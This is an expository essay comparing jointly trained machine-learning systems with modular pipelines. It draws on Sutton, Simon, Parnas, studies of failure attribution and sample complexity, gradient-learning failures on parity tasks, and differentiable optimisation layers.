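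These remedies cannot change which mistakes the earlier stage makes. A translator can learn to tolerate a recogniser's errors, but training it cannot shift those errors from city names to filler words. The recogniser needs information about the final result to make that change. Wang and colleagues arranged this by hand for one component, whereas joint training does it for every parameter the gradient reaches. Engineers can add a symbol for intonation to the transcript if they know it matters, but joint training can also learn to pass on useful cues they haven't noticed. Both advantages depend on having enough examples with final labels, and both matter less as the earlier stage approaches perfection.

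### The bitter lesson

The broadest argument for joint training comes from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of research that general methods that exploit growing computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge. In 1997, a program using massive search beat the world chess champion, dismaying researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go about 20 years later. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed feature detectors.

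Sutton argues that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term but later limits progress, while computation keeps getting cheaper. In his words, "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run". The stages of a pipeline reflect someone's theory of how to divide a task, so on this view they will eventually hold the system back.

Sutton does not discuss pipelines or joint training, though, and some of the successes he cites are weak evidence for joint training. The statistical speech recognisers he praises were themselves built in stages, and the 1997 chess program used little learning. His history supports methods that improve with more computation, including some pipelines.

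The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied about a week later in *A Better Lesson*. He called it "sleight of hand" to say that learning removes the need for human design, because people still design the network, the training procedure and the labels. His main example was the convolutional network, whose designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. He argued that making a network learn this from examples would take many times more computation. He wanted researchers to count all the resources a solution uses, including human effort and energy.

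According to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), the convolutional networks in Sutton's example have since largely given way to methods with even weaker built-in structure, as he would have predicted. The same paper stresses that no system can learn without some prior assumptions, so built-in structure can be reduced but not eliminated. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) argues that scale is necessary but cannot by itself explain recent progress, contrary to the popular reading of Sutton's lesson. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts the lesson but distinguishes knowing about a domain from specialising in it. Engineers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts their folding, but the system still benefits from working only on proteins.

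A reader commenting on Brooks's post suggested a more practical test: whether the knowledge built into a stage excludes wrong solutions without excluding correct ones. The cheque reader's segmenter nearly passes because it produces many possible cuts.

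## The case for separate stages: inspection, testing and repair

The main argument for separate stages is older than machine learning and concerns maintenance more than accuracy. After a system goes into use, engineers have to find its faults, repair them and check that each repair broke nothing else.

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon imagined two watchmakers whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus assembles each watch as a single unit, and if he stops to answer the telephone, the unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and joins ten larger groups into a watch. If he is interrupted, he loses only the group he is working on.

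Suppose the chance of an interruption while adding any one part is p = 0.01. The chance of adding n parts in a row without interruption is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 0.90 for ten parts and about 0.00004 for a thousand. The average number of parts a watchmaker has to add before he gets n in a row is

$$\frac{(1-p)^{-n}-1}{p}$$

For a group of ten, this is about 10.6. Hora needs 111 groups, so he adds about 1,170 parts per watch, while Tempus adds about 2.3 million. (Simon's rougher method made the ratio 4,000 instead of 2,000.)

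Simon's other example is closer to testing. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a thief who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, about 500 attempts are enough, because the thief can check each dial without knowing anything about the others. Testing a single stage can save an engineer work in the same way, provided that a stage that passes its test is actually right.

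Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within each subsystem and only weakly between subsystems. He pictured a building with good insulation between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room. After a few hours, all the cubicles in a room have about the same temperature, though the rooms still differ, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building's temperatures. He thought we might be largely unable to understand complex systems without this structure, because we would have to follow too many interactions at once.

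Ten years later, David Parnas considered where programmers should draw the boundaries between modules, in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). His example was a program that produces an alphabetical index listing each line of text under every word in it. One version had a module for each processing step, such as reading, rearranging, sorting and printing. Most of these modules relied on how the program stored lines in memory, so changing the storage meant rewriting most of them. In the other version, each module hid one design decision from the rest, so changing the storage affected only the module that handled it. Parnas advised programmers against starting from a flowchart of steps. Machine-learning pipelines are usually divided that way, so his argument supports them only if each interface hides how the earlier stage works. A cheque reader meets this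 condition if its recogniser needs only pictures of characters from the segmenter.

When both conditions hold, engineers can locate a fault by looking for the first wrong output, test a stage alone, replace it, or reuse it in another product. Teams can also work in parallel once they agree on the interface. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) lists reasons why joint training is often impractical in large companies. A cloud provider may own one of the models, the training data may sit in different data centres, and a personalisation model may need retraining every few hours while a large language model cannot be retrained that often.

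### One fault, repaired both ways

Suppose a cheque reader begins to mistake 7 for 1 on the cheques of one bank.

In a pipeline, an engineer can collect some misread cheques and check each stage's output in order. If the locator has found the right box and the segmenter's pictures show complete 7s, the fault is probably in the recogniser. But the segmenter may have removed the top bar of each 7 along with a line printed on the form, leaving a stroke that looks like a 1. Retraining the recogniser on such pictures would make it misread real 1s as 7s. To tell these cases apart, the engineer can replace the segmenter's picture with one cut by hand and see whether the pipeline then reads the amount correctly.

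If the recogniser is at fault, the engineer labels some of the bank's 7s, adds them to the training data and reruns the character tests. Those tests should include 1s from other banks, since the retrained recogniser may be more likely to misread them as 7s. The engineer still needs to test whole cheques, because the later stages combine the recogniser's changed scores with other evidence.

A single network that outputs only the amount gives the engineer much less to inspect. The engineer can tell from the errors that the network misreads 7s on this bank's cheques, but not whether it misses the top bar or confuses the bar with the printed line. The engineer usually adds more of the bank's cheques, with their correct amounts, to the training data, retrains the network, and tests it again on every bank and type of cheque, because retraining may have changed any parameter.

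This can still be the easier repair. The bank already has the correct amounts from its own corrections, so nobody has to label characters, and the same new examples could fix the problem whichever cause is responsible. But the engineer is left with little evidence of why the system failed or what else the repair changed.

### When the stages are themselves learned

The comparison so far has assumed that engineers can specify what each stage should do. Sculley, Holt and colleagues, drawing on experience at Google, pointed out in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that people turn to machine learning precisely when they cannot write the desired behaviour as rules. A learned stage therefore has no complete specification, and later stages adapt to its actual behaviour, including its faults. They summed this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If one input to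 a model changes, retraining may change the weight given to every other input.

Suppose a recogniser reports 95% confidence on a group of characters that it reads correctly only 80% of the time, and the next stage sends anything below 90% to a person. If an engineer corrects the overconfidence, the recogniser reports 80% for those characters and the next stage sends all of them to a person, even though the readings have not changed.

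Sculley and colleagues also warned against adding quick corrections on top of an existing model. A team might train a small model to change doubtful 1s into 7s on the one bank's cheques instead of repairing the recogniser. If another team later improves the recogniser, most of the remaining doubtful 1s may be real 1s, and the correction will wrongly change them into 7s. After several such layers, improving any one model can make the whole system worse, which they called an improvement deadlock. Other teams may also be using a model's output without its owners knowing. One remedy is to keep a frozen version of each output until engineers have checked its replacement, but this means relying on older models and maintaining several versions. Sculley and colleagues gave no measurements of how common these problems are.

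Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, measured how much each stage contributed to the failures of a system that writes captions for pictures. It had three learned stages. A visual detector listed words for things in the picture, a language model used the words to write 500 possible captions without seeing the picture, and a reranker chose the caption that fitted the picture best. The researchers paid online workers to correct the output of one stage, ran the rest of the system on the corrected version, and asked workers to judge the new caption. They did this for 1,000 pictures:

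| Stage corrected by people | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected work on the detector to help more than work on the reranker. The experiment showed the opposite, and correcting and judging all three stages cost only $1,850. But the experiment may overstate the benefit of improving the reranker. Workers who corrected it chose the final caption from the ten best candidates, whereas those who corrected the language model could only remove bad captions, not write better ones. The effect of perfect human correction is also little guide to how hard it would be to build a better stage.

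The three separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 points gained by correcting everything, so the stages behaved almost independently on average, though not in every case. Correcting only the detector's words for activities slightly reduced the share of satisfactory captions, to 57.1%. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, removing the wrong word "computer" from the list made the caption worse, because the language model gave a bear in glasses a low probability and produced a caption about a person instead. Nushi and colleagues' method depends on interfaces that people can read and correct, such as a list of words or a caption.

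### Better stages, worse systems

When engineers change an earlier stage, the later stages may still be adapted to its old faults. Engineers can usually retrain the later stages, but Wu and colleagues showed that this doesn't always solve the problem. They define a self-defeating improvement as a change that makes one model better by its own measure but makes a later model worse, even after the later model is retrained.

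Their case study was a system that detects cars and pedestrians with two cameras mounted side by side. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and this shift, the disparity, is larger for nearby objects. The first stage estimates the disparity at each point, a fixed formula turns it into a distance, and separate detectors then look for cars and pedestrians. Wu and colleagues trained one version of the first stage to minimise errors in distance and another to minimise errors in disparity, the measure they used to evaluate that stage. They retrained two kinds of detector on the output of each version. The detection scores are average precision, on a scale of 100:

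| | Trained on distance | Trained on disparity | True disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity error | 1.28 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

The second version scored better on the first stage's measure, but both car detectors got worse. Distance is calculated by dividing a constant by the disparity, so the same disparity error matters more for distant objects. With a constant of 400, disparities of 40 and 8 pixels mean distances of 10 and 50 metres. Underestimating each disparity by one pixel moves the nearby object to about 10.3 metres and the distant one to about 57. The disparity measure gives these errors equal weight, so training on it sacrificed accuracy on distant points, and most of the cars were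 fairly far away. This is the objective mismatch that advocates of joint training complain about.

The pedestrian result has a different cause. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the second version was more accurate, yet Point-RCNN's score fell by almost seven points. Wu and colleagues had trained the detector on pedestrians at all distances, and they suggest that it learned their shape less well because the distant examples had become noisier. When they retrained it on nearby pedestrians only, it scored 34.20 with the second version and 30.53 with the first. The more accurate version now scored higher, but still slightly below the original combination's 34.42. Frustum PointNet did improve, from 43.02 to 46.14.

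The last column shows that better disparity estimates can help a great deal if the improvement covers all distances. Testing the first stage separately at each range would have revealed the trade-off between near and far distances that was hidden by a single average. Sculley and colleagues had recommended such tests on separate slices of the data. Wu and colleagues propose tighter interfaces, for example by calibrating a model's outputs so that their distribution stays similar after an update. Their study shows that self-defeating improvements happen in a realistic system, but it can't establish how often because it compares only one pair of first-stage models on one dataset.

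Changes that pass their own tests can still do harm in combination. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system that detects faked medical images and revises itself in rounds. In one configuration, it accepted seven changes at once, each safe on its own. Together they reversed the balance between the two kinds of error. The system then recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, and ten further rounds did not fix the problem.

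### Finding faults among language-model agents

Many recent systems consist of several agents, which are language models that have different instructions and tools and pass messages to one another. One may plan the work, another search the web and a third check the answer. People can read everything the agents exchange, so faults ought to be easy to find.

When a system of several AI agents fails, it is often hard to tell which component caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the first benchmark for this problem, with 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that developers could not reliably find the cause in at least 21% of those cases, because the logs recorded what each agent wrote but not what it had received. They collected 220 failures from three systems with complete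 records. A language model that could search the full record and was given the correct answer to the task named the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. Re-running the system from a suspected step raised accuracy on steps to only 33.3%.

The language models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Long records are particularly difficult, according to *DCFA* (2026). A language model may not be the best tool for finding the faulty step. In *StepFinder*, Zhu (2026) reports that a small model that scores each step without generating text did this more accurately than methods based on language models, and took 79% less time than the fastest of them.

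Part of the difficulty is deciding which error counts as the fault. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because until then the system could still have recovered. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) blames the earliest step whose correction would have rescued the task, which here is the invention. Both rules are sensible, but they lead to different repairs. Human experts in Chen and colleagues' study also disagreed at first. Their initial agreement was 0.72 on the component and 0.64 on the step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

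### What the interface has to provide

Some benefits of a pipeline require only that its stages be trained separately. Teams can work on different stages at the same time, a company can buy one stage from a supplier, and retraining the recogniser doesn't change the segmenter's parameters. These benefits would remain even if the stages exchanged lists of numbers that nobody could interpret.

To locate a fault, someone must also be able to tell whether an intermediate output is right. A picture either contains one whole character or it doesn't, so a label can record the correct answer. An agent's plan is just as readable, but it may be partly right, or wrong in a way that a later agent should have caught. The stages of such a system can be inspected separately, like the dials of Simon's safe, but inspection doesn't reliably show whether each one is right.

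Replacing a stage can break a system even if the new stage's output has the same meaning as the old one's. In Wu and colleagues' system, the first stage output a disparity at every point both before and after the change, but its errors moved from near objects to distant ones. An interface between learned stages therefore has to specify where errors may fall and how large they may be, as well as what the output means. No specification is likely to cover every pattern of error that a later stage might depend on, so engineers still have to test the whole system after each change. Testing stages individually reduces this work because engineers can reject bad versions early and have fewer places to look for the fault when the final test fails.

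Engineers can locate faults in a jointly trained system if it has intermediate outputs that they can check against labels. They can look for the first wrong output, as in a pipeline. The repair is harder to confine to one stage, because retraining the whole system can change all of those outputs at once.

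## Whether the final error alone can train every stage

Joint training relies on the final labels containing enough information to correct every part of the system. Whether they do depends on how many examples are available and how much the final error changes when a single part improves.

In learning theory, the sample complexity is the smallest number of random examples with which some learning method achieves a failure rate of at most ε, such as 1%, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here δ is a small probability of drawing unlucky examples, such as 5%. If one of the candidate systems is perfect, the sample complexity is roughly D/ε, so halving the permitted failure rate roughly doubles the data needed. D is the VC dimension, which measures the candidates' flexibility as the largest number of inputs to which they can give every possible combination of yes-or-no answers.

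### Checking for rare failures

Even checking a finished system takes a huge amount of data when failures must be extremely rare, as in driving. If a system fails on one input in ten million, engineers must test it on about ten million inputs, on average, to see one failure. With far fewer inputs, they cannot distinguish it from a system that fails half as often. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua concluded that directly checking a failure rate of ε takes on the order of 1/ε examples.

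They proposed a way round this for failures that require several faults at once. Suppose a car fails to brake only if its camera, radar and laser detectors all miss the vehicle ahead. If the faults are independent, the probability of all three is the product of their separate probabilities, and engineers can bound each of these with far less data. When a test of m examples shows no faults of any of T kinds, the paper's bound on each fault's rate p is

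$$p \le \frac{4\ln(T/\delta)}{m}$$

With a million examples, three faults and 95% confidence, the rate of each fault is at most about 1.6 in 100,000. Multiplying the three bounds gives about 4 in 10¹⁵, a rate that would take more than 200 trillion examples to check directly. The faults need not be completely independent, since the bound rises by a third if each is at most 10% more likely when the others have occurred.

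The arithmetic is right, but almost all of the gain comes from assuming near-independence. If heavy spray blinds all three sensors on one input in a million, they fail together at more than 200 million times the bound. A test on a million examples has a 37% chance of including no such input and so missing the problem.

Measuring the dependence between camera and radar misses from ordinary data takes as many examples as measuring their combined miss rate directly. To show that the radar misses fewer than one in 100,000 of the vehicles that the camera misses, engineers need about 300,000 camera misses in which the radar worked every time. (With no faults in n trials, the 95% upper limit on the fault rate is about 3/n.) If the camera misses one vehicle in a million, collecting those cases takes about 300 billion examples. Checking the combined rate of one in 100 billion directly would also take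 about 300 billion.

Engineers can cause camera misses by covering the lens or simulating glare, but they must then show that these misses resemble real ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua instead assume, plausibly, that a detector is no more likely to miss a vehicle in a dangerous position than the average vehicle. They reason that dangerous vehicles are close and that unusual ones are more often at the roadside than directly ahead. The reliability of the bound depends on such judgements about rare cases.

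Multiplying the failure rates also requires redundancy, which a modular design may lack. In a chain like the cheque reader's, any one failed stage can spoil the result, so the failure rates roughly add up. If two end-to-end networks use different sensors and either can apply the brakes, both must miss a hazard before the car hits it. Engineers could count each network's misses separately and multiply the rates in the same way. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's claim that no end-to-end system can have such a bound therefore applies to a single network, not to a redundant pair. In either design, redundancy reduces missed hazards but increases false alarms.

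Their bound for the whole car adds up the failure probabilities of its modules, doubles the sum, and adds the probability of a failure when every module works properly. They assume this last term is close to zero and give a sudden tyre explosion as an example of such a failure. But the term also covers hazards that nobody built a module for, and modules that each work properly but behave badly together. If such failures occur once in ten million inputs, the bound cannot fall below that rate however reliable the modules are, and checking for them directly again takes tens of millions of examples.

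All of this concerns checking a system, and the proof does not show that separate stages make learning easier. Shashua later acknowledged this gap in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022).

### Easy parts that cannot be learned together

Gradient descent can also fail to learn from examples that contain all the necessary information. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) showed this in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, using small images that each contain one straight line sloping up or down. The system receives k images and must decide whether the number of downward lines is even or odd, a property called parity. One network scores each image, and another combines the scores.

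Some systems trained on the final answer alone, while others also received a label for the slope in each image. With the image labels, training quickly reached a good solution for every number of images tested. With the final answer alone, it worked for one or two images but failed completely for three or more, even with 20,000 training steps instead of 2,500.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose the system judges each image correctly with probability p, makes independent mistakes, and combines its judgements perfectly. Two mistakes cancel out, so the final answer is right with probability

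$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{(2p-1)^k}{2}$$

At 55% accuracy per image, the final answer for three images is right 50.05% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The table shows how many percentage points the final accuracy gains if accuracy on just one of the images rises by one point:

| Images (k) | Gain when the system starts at 55% per image | Gain when it starts at 95% per image |
|---|---|---|
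| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.73 |

Early in training, each extra image cuts the benefit of improving one judgement by a factor of ten, because when the other judgements are nearly random, correcting one is almost as likely to spoil the final answer as to fix it. The experiment uses one network to judge all the images, which makes the gain k times larger but leaves the pattern much the same. When each image has its own label, adding images does not reduce the benefit of an improvement.

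Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved a version of this for idealised images with d pixels. They measured how much the gradient would differ if another rule for labelling the images were the true one, and found that this signal is at most proportional to

$$\left(\sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{d}}\right)^{k}$$

For ordinary images and small k, the quantity in brackets is well below one, so the signal shrinks very quickly as k grows. The gradient then points in almost the same direction whichever rule is right. The proof covers any differentiable network, so adding layers would not solve the problem.

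An earlier study of a similar task attributed failure to local minima, points where every small change increases the loss. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead attribute it to gradients with too little signal and too much noise. With three or more images, the signal at the start of training was so weak that random variation between examples, or even rounding in the computer's arithmetic, could hide it.

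Glasmachers found a similar training failure on a task that doesn't involve parity. His basic module receives one of ten symbols, passes it through four hidden units, and has to output the same symbol. It has 94 parameters and is easy to train. He stacked several modules and trained the whole chain to reproduce its input. The training effort rose about tenfold with each added module. With five modules, eight of ten runs had not succeeded after a billion gradient computations.

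He also placed these modules on top of a network that reads handwritten digits with about 99.3% accuracy. With one module, accuracy was still almost 99%. With two, only three of ten runs learned to recognise all ten digits, and with four, learning failed entirely. Starting the digit reader with well-tuned filters did not help, though training left those filters intact.

In another test, a simulated robot had to choose five moves in advance. One module learned to predict the effect of each move while another learned to choose the moves. Joint training worked in 47 of 100 runs. In the others, the robot usually just turned on the spot, which avoided penalties. Yet the prediction module learned well when trained on random moves, and the choosing module learned well when given accurate predictions. Glasmachers' explanation is that no module receives a useful correction while none of them works.

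### Why large networks can be trained anyway

Glasmachers called his examples "somewhat contrived" and left open whether real systems would have the same limits. Engineers now routinely train networks with dozens of layers end to end, so depth alone does not prevent this kind of training.

Unlike Glasmachers' stack, most large networks today have residual connections, which add a module's input to its output. In Glasmachers' stack, the gradient passes backwards through hidden units whose slope is never more than 1/4, so it can shrink at every module. With a residual connection, a module with input h outputs h + F(h). Its slope is 1 + F′(h), which stays close to one while F contributes little. Residual connections would also make the copying task almost trivial, because an untrained module with a small F would already pass on its input nearly unchanged.

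Pretraining helps by giving the system parts that already work. In the table above, a system that starts at 95% per image keeps most of the benefit of each improvement, even with four images. But pretraining has to cover enough of the system. Glasmachers' well-tuned filters did not help because every correction still had to pass through four untrained modules.

*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* analyses how far a partly competent model can improve when only its final answers are checked. Suppose a model solves ten-step problems half the time. If it fails independently on each block of ten steps, it solves a hundred-step problem about once in a thousand attempts, so training directly on long problems rarely produces a success to learn from. In the paper's method, the model breaks long problems into shorter ones, learns those, and combines them into longer solutions, so it initially needs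 competence only on the short blocks. The proof assumes that the same rule applies at every step, so that any stretch of a long problem is a valid short problem.

Larger datasets can help to find a weak signal, but detecting a signal ten times weaker takes about a hundred times as many examples. For a system that starts at 55% accuracy per image, each additional image in the parity task would therefore multiply the data needed by roughly a hundred. More data and computing power could plausibly meet one or two such increases, but not ten.

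The structure of the task probably matters most. In parity, partial success earns almost no credit because one wrong judgement reverses the answer. A speech recogniser can improve gradually, since learning even a few common words lowers its loss. Its labels also carry more information, because a transcript gives the correct answer for every word, while a parity label is a single bit for the whole input. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly finds that training on outcomes favours tracking whether each step is correct, but less so if a shortcut predicts the outcome or the steps only loosely determine it.

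### Learning from answers or from worked solutions

Until 2022, theorists had mainly shown that learning from final answers could fail. Wies and colleagues then proved that intermediate labels can make an otherwise unlearnable task learnable. In their main example, which is also about parity, the system must decide whether an unknown half of a string of d bits contains an even or odd number of ones. The intermediate labels give the parity of each pair of bits in that half, then of each group of four, and so on up to the answer. A simple recurrent network trained with these labels can learn the task from a number of examples and training steps that grows only polynomially with d, whereas the computation needed to train a neural network without them grows exponentially.

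The final answers contain enough information to identify which bits count. Each example gives one equation about those bits, so for 30 bits, slightly more than 30 random examples are normally enough, and an ordinary program for solving such equations would find the answer quickly. Yet when Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks on a similar parity task, they saw no progress at around 30 bits.

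Wies and colleagues train their network with the correct results of earlier steps, but in use it has to rely on its own results. They showed that the final error rate is at most the sum of the error rates at each step. If each of 100 steps goes wrong once in 10,000 cases, the final answer is wrong at most 1% of the time.

With enough intermediate labels, a model can efficiently learn any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions are so hard to learn from final answers alone that no efficient method does noticeably better than guessing. Somebody has to supply the intermediate steps, however. People can do this for arithmetic, but nobody can write down every step by which a person recognises a handwritten 7.

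Other theorists have asked how much data the intermediate steps save, leaving aside computation. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) models a system that applies one rule T times and adds each result to its input, as a language model does when it writes. The last result is the answer. If the possible rules have VC dimension D, a learner that sees only answers may need a number of examples proportional to D × T, while one that sees every step needs at most about D × log T. Both are tested only on the answer.

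Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, removed the remaining logarithm. If D is finite and the steps use a finite set of symbols, the number of examples needed by a learner that sees every step does not depend on T. For learners that see only answers, they constructed classes of rules for which the number of examples grows with T at almost any rate between no growth and linear growth.

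A simplified version of their construction shows how the gap can arise. A hidden list has 200 bits, and the first 100 are known to be zeros. Each question gives a starting place from 1 to 100. The rule reads the next 100 bits one at a time, and the last one is the answer. A learner that sees only answers discovers one unknown bit per example, so it needs to see nearly every starting place. But a single full solution from place 100 lists bits 101 to 200, which are the answers to all 100 questions.

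The gap disappears if the number of possible rules is limited. Joshi and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed then grows at most logarithmically with the number of rules, for both kinds of learner and any number of steps T. A network with N parameters of 16 bits each has at most 2^(16N) versions, so its bound is proportional to N regardless of T. Finding the right version from answers alone may still require an impractical amount of computation.

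Language models usually choose each word at random from a set of probabilities, and *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) includes this randomness in its model. It studies rules that calculate the next symbol's probability from the last d symbols, repeated for d² steps. Ignoring logarithms, a learner needs at most about d/ε examples that show every step, but about d²/ε if it sees only final symbols. For d = 100, the difference is a hundredfold. The paper found no ratio that holds for every class of rules at the same accuracy. It also shows that no efficient method can learn these d-symbol rules from final symbols alone, assuming that learning parity from noisy labels is as hard as theorists believe.

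In reinforcement learning, the learner may see every step without knowing which ones were good. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that a single total reward at the end is enough to learn from, without a separate reward for each step, if the data include the situations and actions that the new policy will encounter. The extra data needed grows at most polynomially with the number of steps. Their method estimates a reward for each step so that the sums match the recorded totals. If two attempts differ in one step and score 7 and 5, that step accounts for the difference. A pipeline trained only on final labels has no such record of steps, because it has to develop its own intermediate outputs.

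The large savings in data from seeing every step apply to systems that reuse one rule, a description that fits a language model better than a cheque reader. Joshi and colleagues note that if each step has its own rule, the number of examples needed grows linearly with the number of steps in the worst case, even for a learner that sees every step. Learning from answers alone then takes at most a logarithmic factor more. These bounds also assume that the steps exchange symbols from a finite set. If they exchange real numbers, the class of input-to-answer functions can have infinite complexity even when each step's rule is simple, so the bounds no longer guarantee that final answers are enough. For a short pipeline that exchanges symbols, this theory gives little reason to expect intermediate labels to save much data. Those labels may still be essential for training, as they were with three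 images of lines, because gradient descent may not find a solution even when the final labels determine it.

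## Engineered structure that gradients can pass through

Engineers already have good algorithms for some parts of a task, so those parts need no learning. For example, a standard program can find the quickest route from the travel time on every road. One compromise between a pipeline and a fully learned system keeps the existing algorithm, makes it differentiable, and trains the networks around it on the final objective. Researchers often call this differentiable programming, and the cheque reader's graphs were an early case. Many recent examples contain a solver, a program that finds the best choice under given constraints. In decision-focused learning, a network predicts the solver's inputs, and engineers train the network on the quality of the resulting choice.

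### Why a solver blocks the gradient

Road A takes 10 minutes and road B takes 12, but a model predicts 11.5 for A and 11 for B, so the route planner picks B and loses 2 minutes. The loss stays at 2 until the prediction for A falls below 11, and then it drops to zero. The slope is zero on both sides of the jump, so gradient descent does not change the predictions.

Linear programs, in which the costs and constraints are all linear, behave the same way. The survey *Decision-Focused Learning: Foundations, State of the Art, Benchmark and Future Opportunities* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) explains that the best solution always lies at one of the finitely many corners of the set of allowed choices. A small change in the costs almost always leaves the same corner best.

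### Four ways to get a useful slope

**A soft minimum.** Instead of picking the cheapest option during training, the system can give every option a weight that falls as its predicted cost ĉ rises:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-\hat c_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-\hat c_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ controls how sharply the weights favour the cheapest option. They are the slopes of the soft minimum, −τ log Σ e^(−ĉ/τ), which at τ = 1 is the cheque reader's forward penalty. The planner's training loss becomes 2 minutes times the weight on B:

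| Temperature τ | Weight on A | Training loss | Slope for A's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00005 | 2.00 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 1.99 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 1.24 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 1.02 | 0.05 |

The slope for B has the same size and the opposite sign, so gradient descent lowers the prediction for A and raises the prediction for B. A very low temperature brings back the original problem, and a very high temperature makes the roads look almost interchangeable.

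The softened loss is also biased. If the network predicts the true times of 10 and 12, the slope at τ = 1 is still 0.21, and training pushes the predictions further apart. Predictions of 5 and 17 would score better than the true times. The sum over options can also have too many terms to compute directly. A grid of 5 × 5 junctions has 70 routes from corner to corner if drivers only go north or east, and one of 20 × 20 has about 35 billion. An efficient recursion can compute the sum for routes, but many scheduling problems have no such shortcut.

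**Noise and averaging.** The system can instead add random noise η to the predicted costs, run the ordinary solver x* many times, and average its answers:

$$\bar x(\hat c) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} x^*\!\left(\hat c + \varepsilon\,\eta^{(m)}\right)$$

With Gumbel noise of size ε = 1, the planner picks road A about 38% of the time, the same share as the soft minimum at τ = 1. This share changes smoothly with the predictions. For normally distributed noise, the slope can be estimated by multiplying each answer by its noise, averaging the products and dividing by ε. The method works with any solver because it uses only the solver's answers, but it needs M solver runs per example. Mandi and colleagues note that less noise approximates the real choice more closely but makes the slope estimates less stable.

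**A surrogate loss.** The smoother substitute that Elmachtoub and Grigas used for the excess cost is called SPO+. For true costs c and a set S of allowed choices, it is

$$L_{\text{SPO+}} = \max_{x \in S}\,(c - 2\hat c)^\top x + 2\hat c^\top x^*(c) - c^\top x^*(c)$$

The surrogate loss is never lower than the true excess cost, and it has no jumps. Its slope is 2[x*(c) − x*(2ĉ − c)], which takes one extra run of the solver to compute. In the two-road example, 2ĉ − c is 13 for A and 10 for B, so the solver picks B, although A is truly the best road. The slope is therefore +2 for A's prediction and −2 for B's. The surrogate loss is 3 minutes, compared with a true excess of 2. It reaches zero once the network predicts that A is at least one minute quicker, which is half the real difference, and the loss then stops changing the predictions. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize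 Method* (2021) derives conditions under which a nearly minimal surrogate loss guarantees nearly optimal decisions. The method needs the true cost of every road as a training label, so it is not end-to-end learning in the strict sense.

**Differentiating the optimality conditions.** Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, made a solver into a network layer. Leaving out equality constraints, the layer finds the z that minimises ½zᵀQz + qᵀz subject to Gz ≤ h. The best z satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which include

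$$Qz + q + G^\top\lambda = 0, \qquad \lambda_i\,(Gz - h)_i = 0$$

Each λ measures how strongly its constraint limits the solution, and is zero if the constraint has no effect. When the inputs change slightly, z and λ must change so that the equations still hold. Differentiating the equations therefore gives a linear system for the derivatives of z and λ with respect to the inputs.

Suppose a car's controller chooses the speed z closest to a desired speed v without exceeding a limit h. It minimises ½(z − v)² subject to z ≤ h, so the conditions are z − v + λ = 0 and λ(z − h) = 0. If v is 50 and h is 30, then z = 30 and λ = 20. Differentiating the second condition gives dz = dh, so raising the limit by one raises the chosen speed by one, while raising the desired speed doesn't affect it. As long as the desired speed exceeds the limit, training on the final error can correct a network that reads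 the limit from a road sign, but not one that proposes the desired speed.

This method finds exact slopes, but for a linear route problem those slopes are zero, so engineers can add a small quadratic penalty during training and remove it afterwards. For example, adding the square of each road's traffic share to the planner's objective puts 37.5% of the traffic on A, close to the 38% from the soft minimum.

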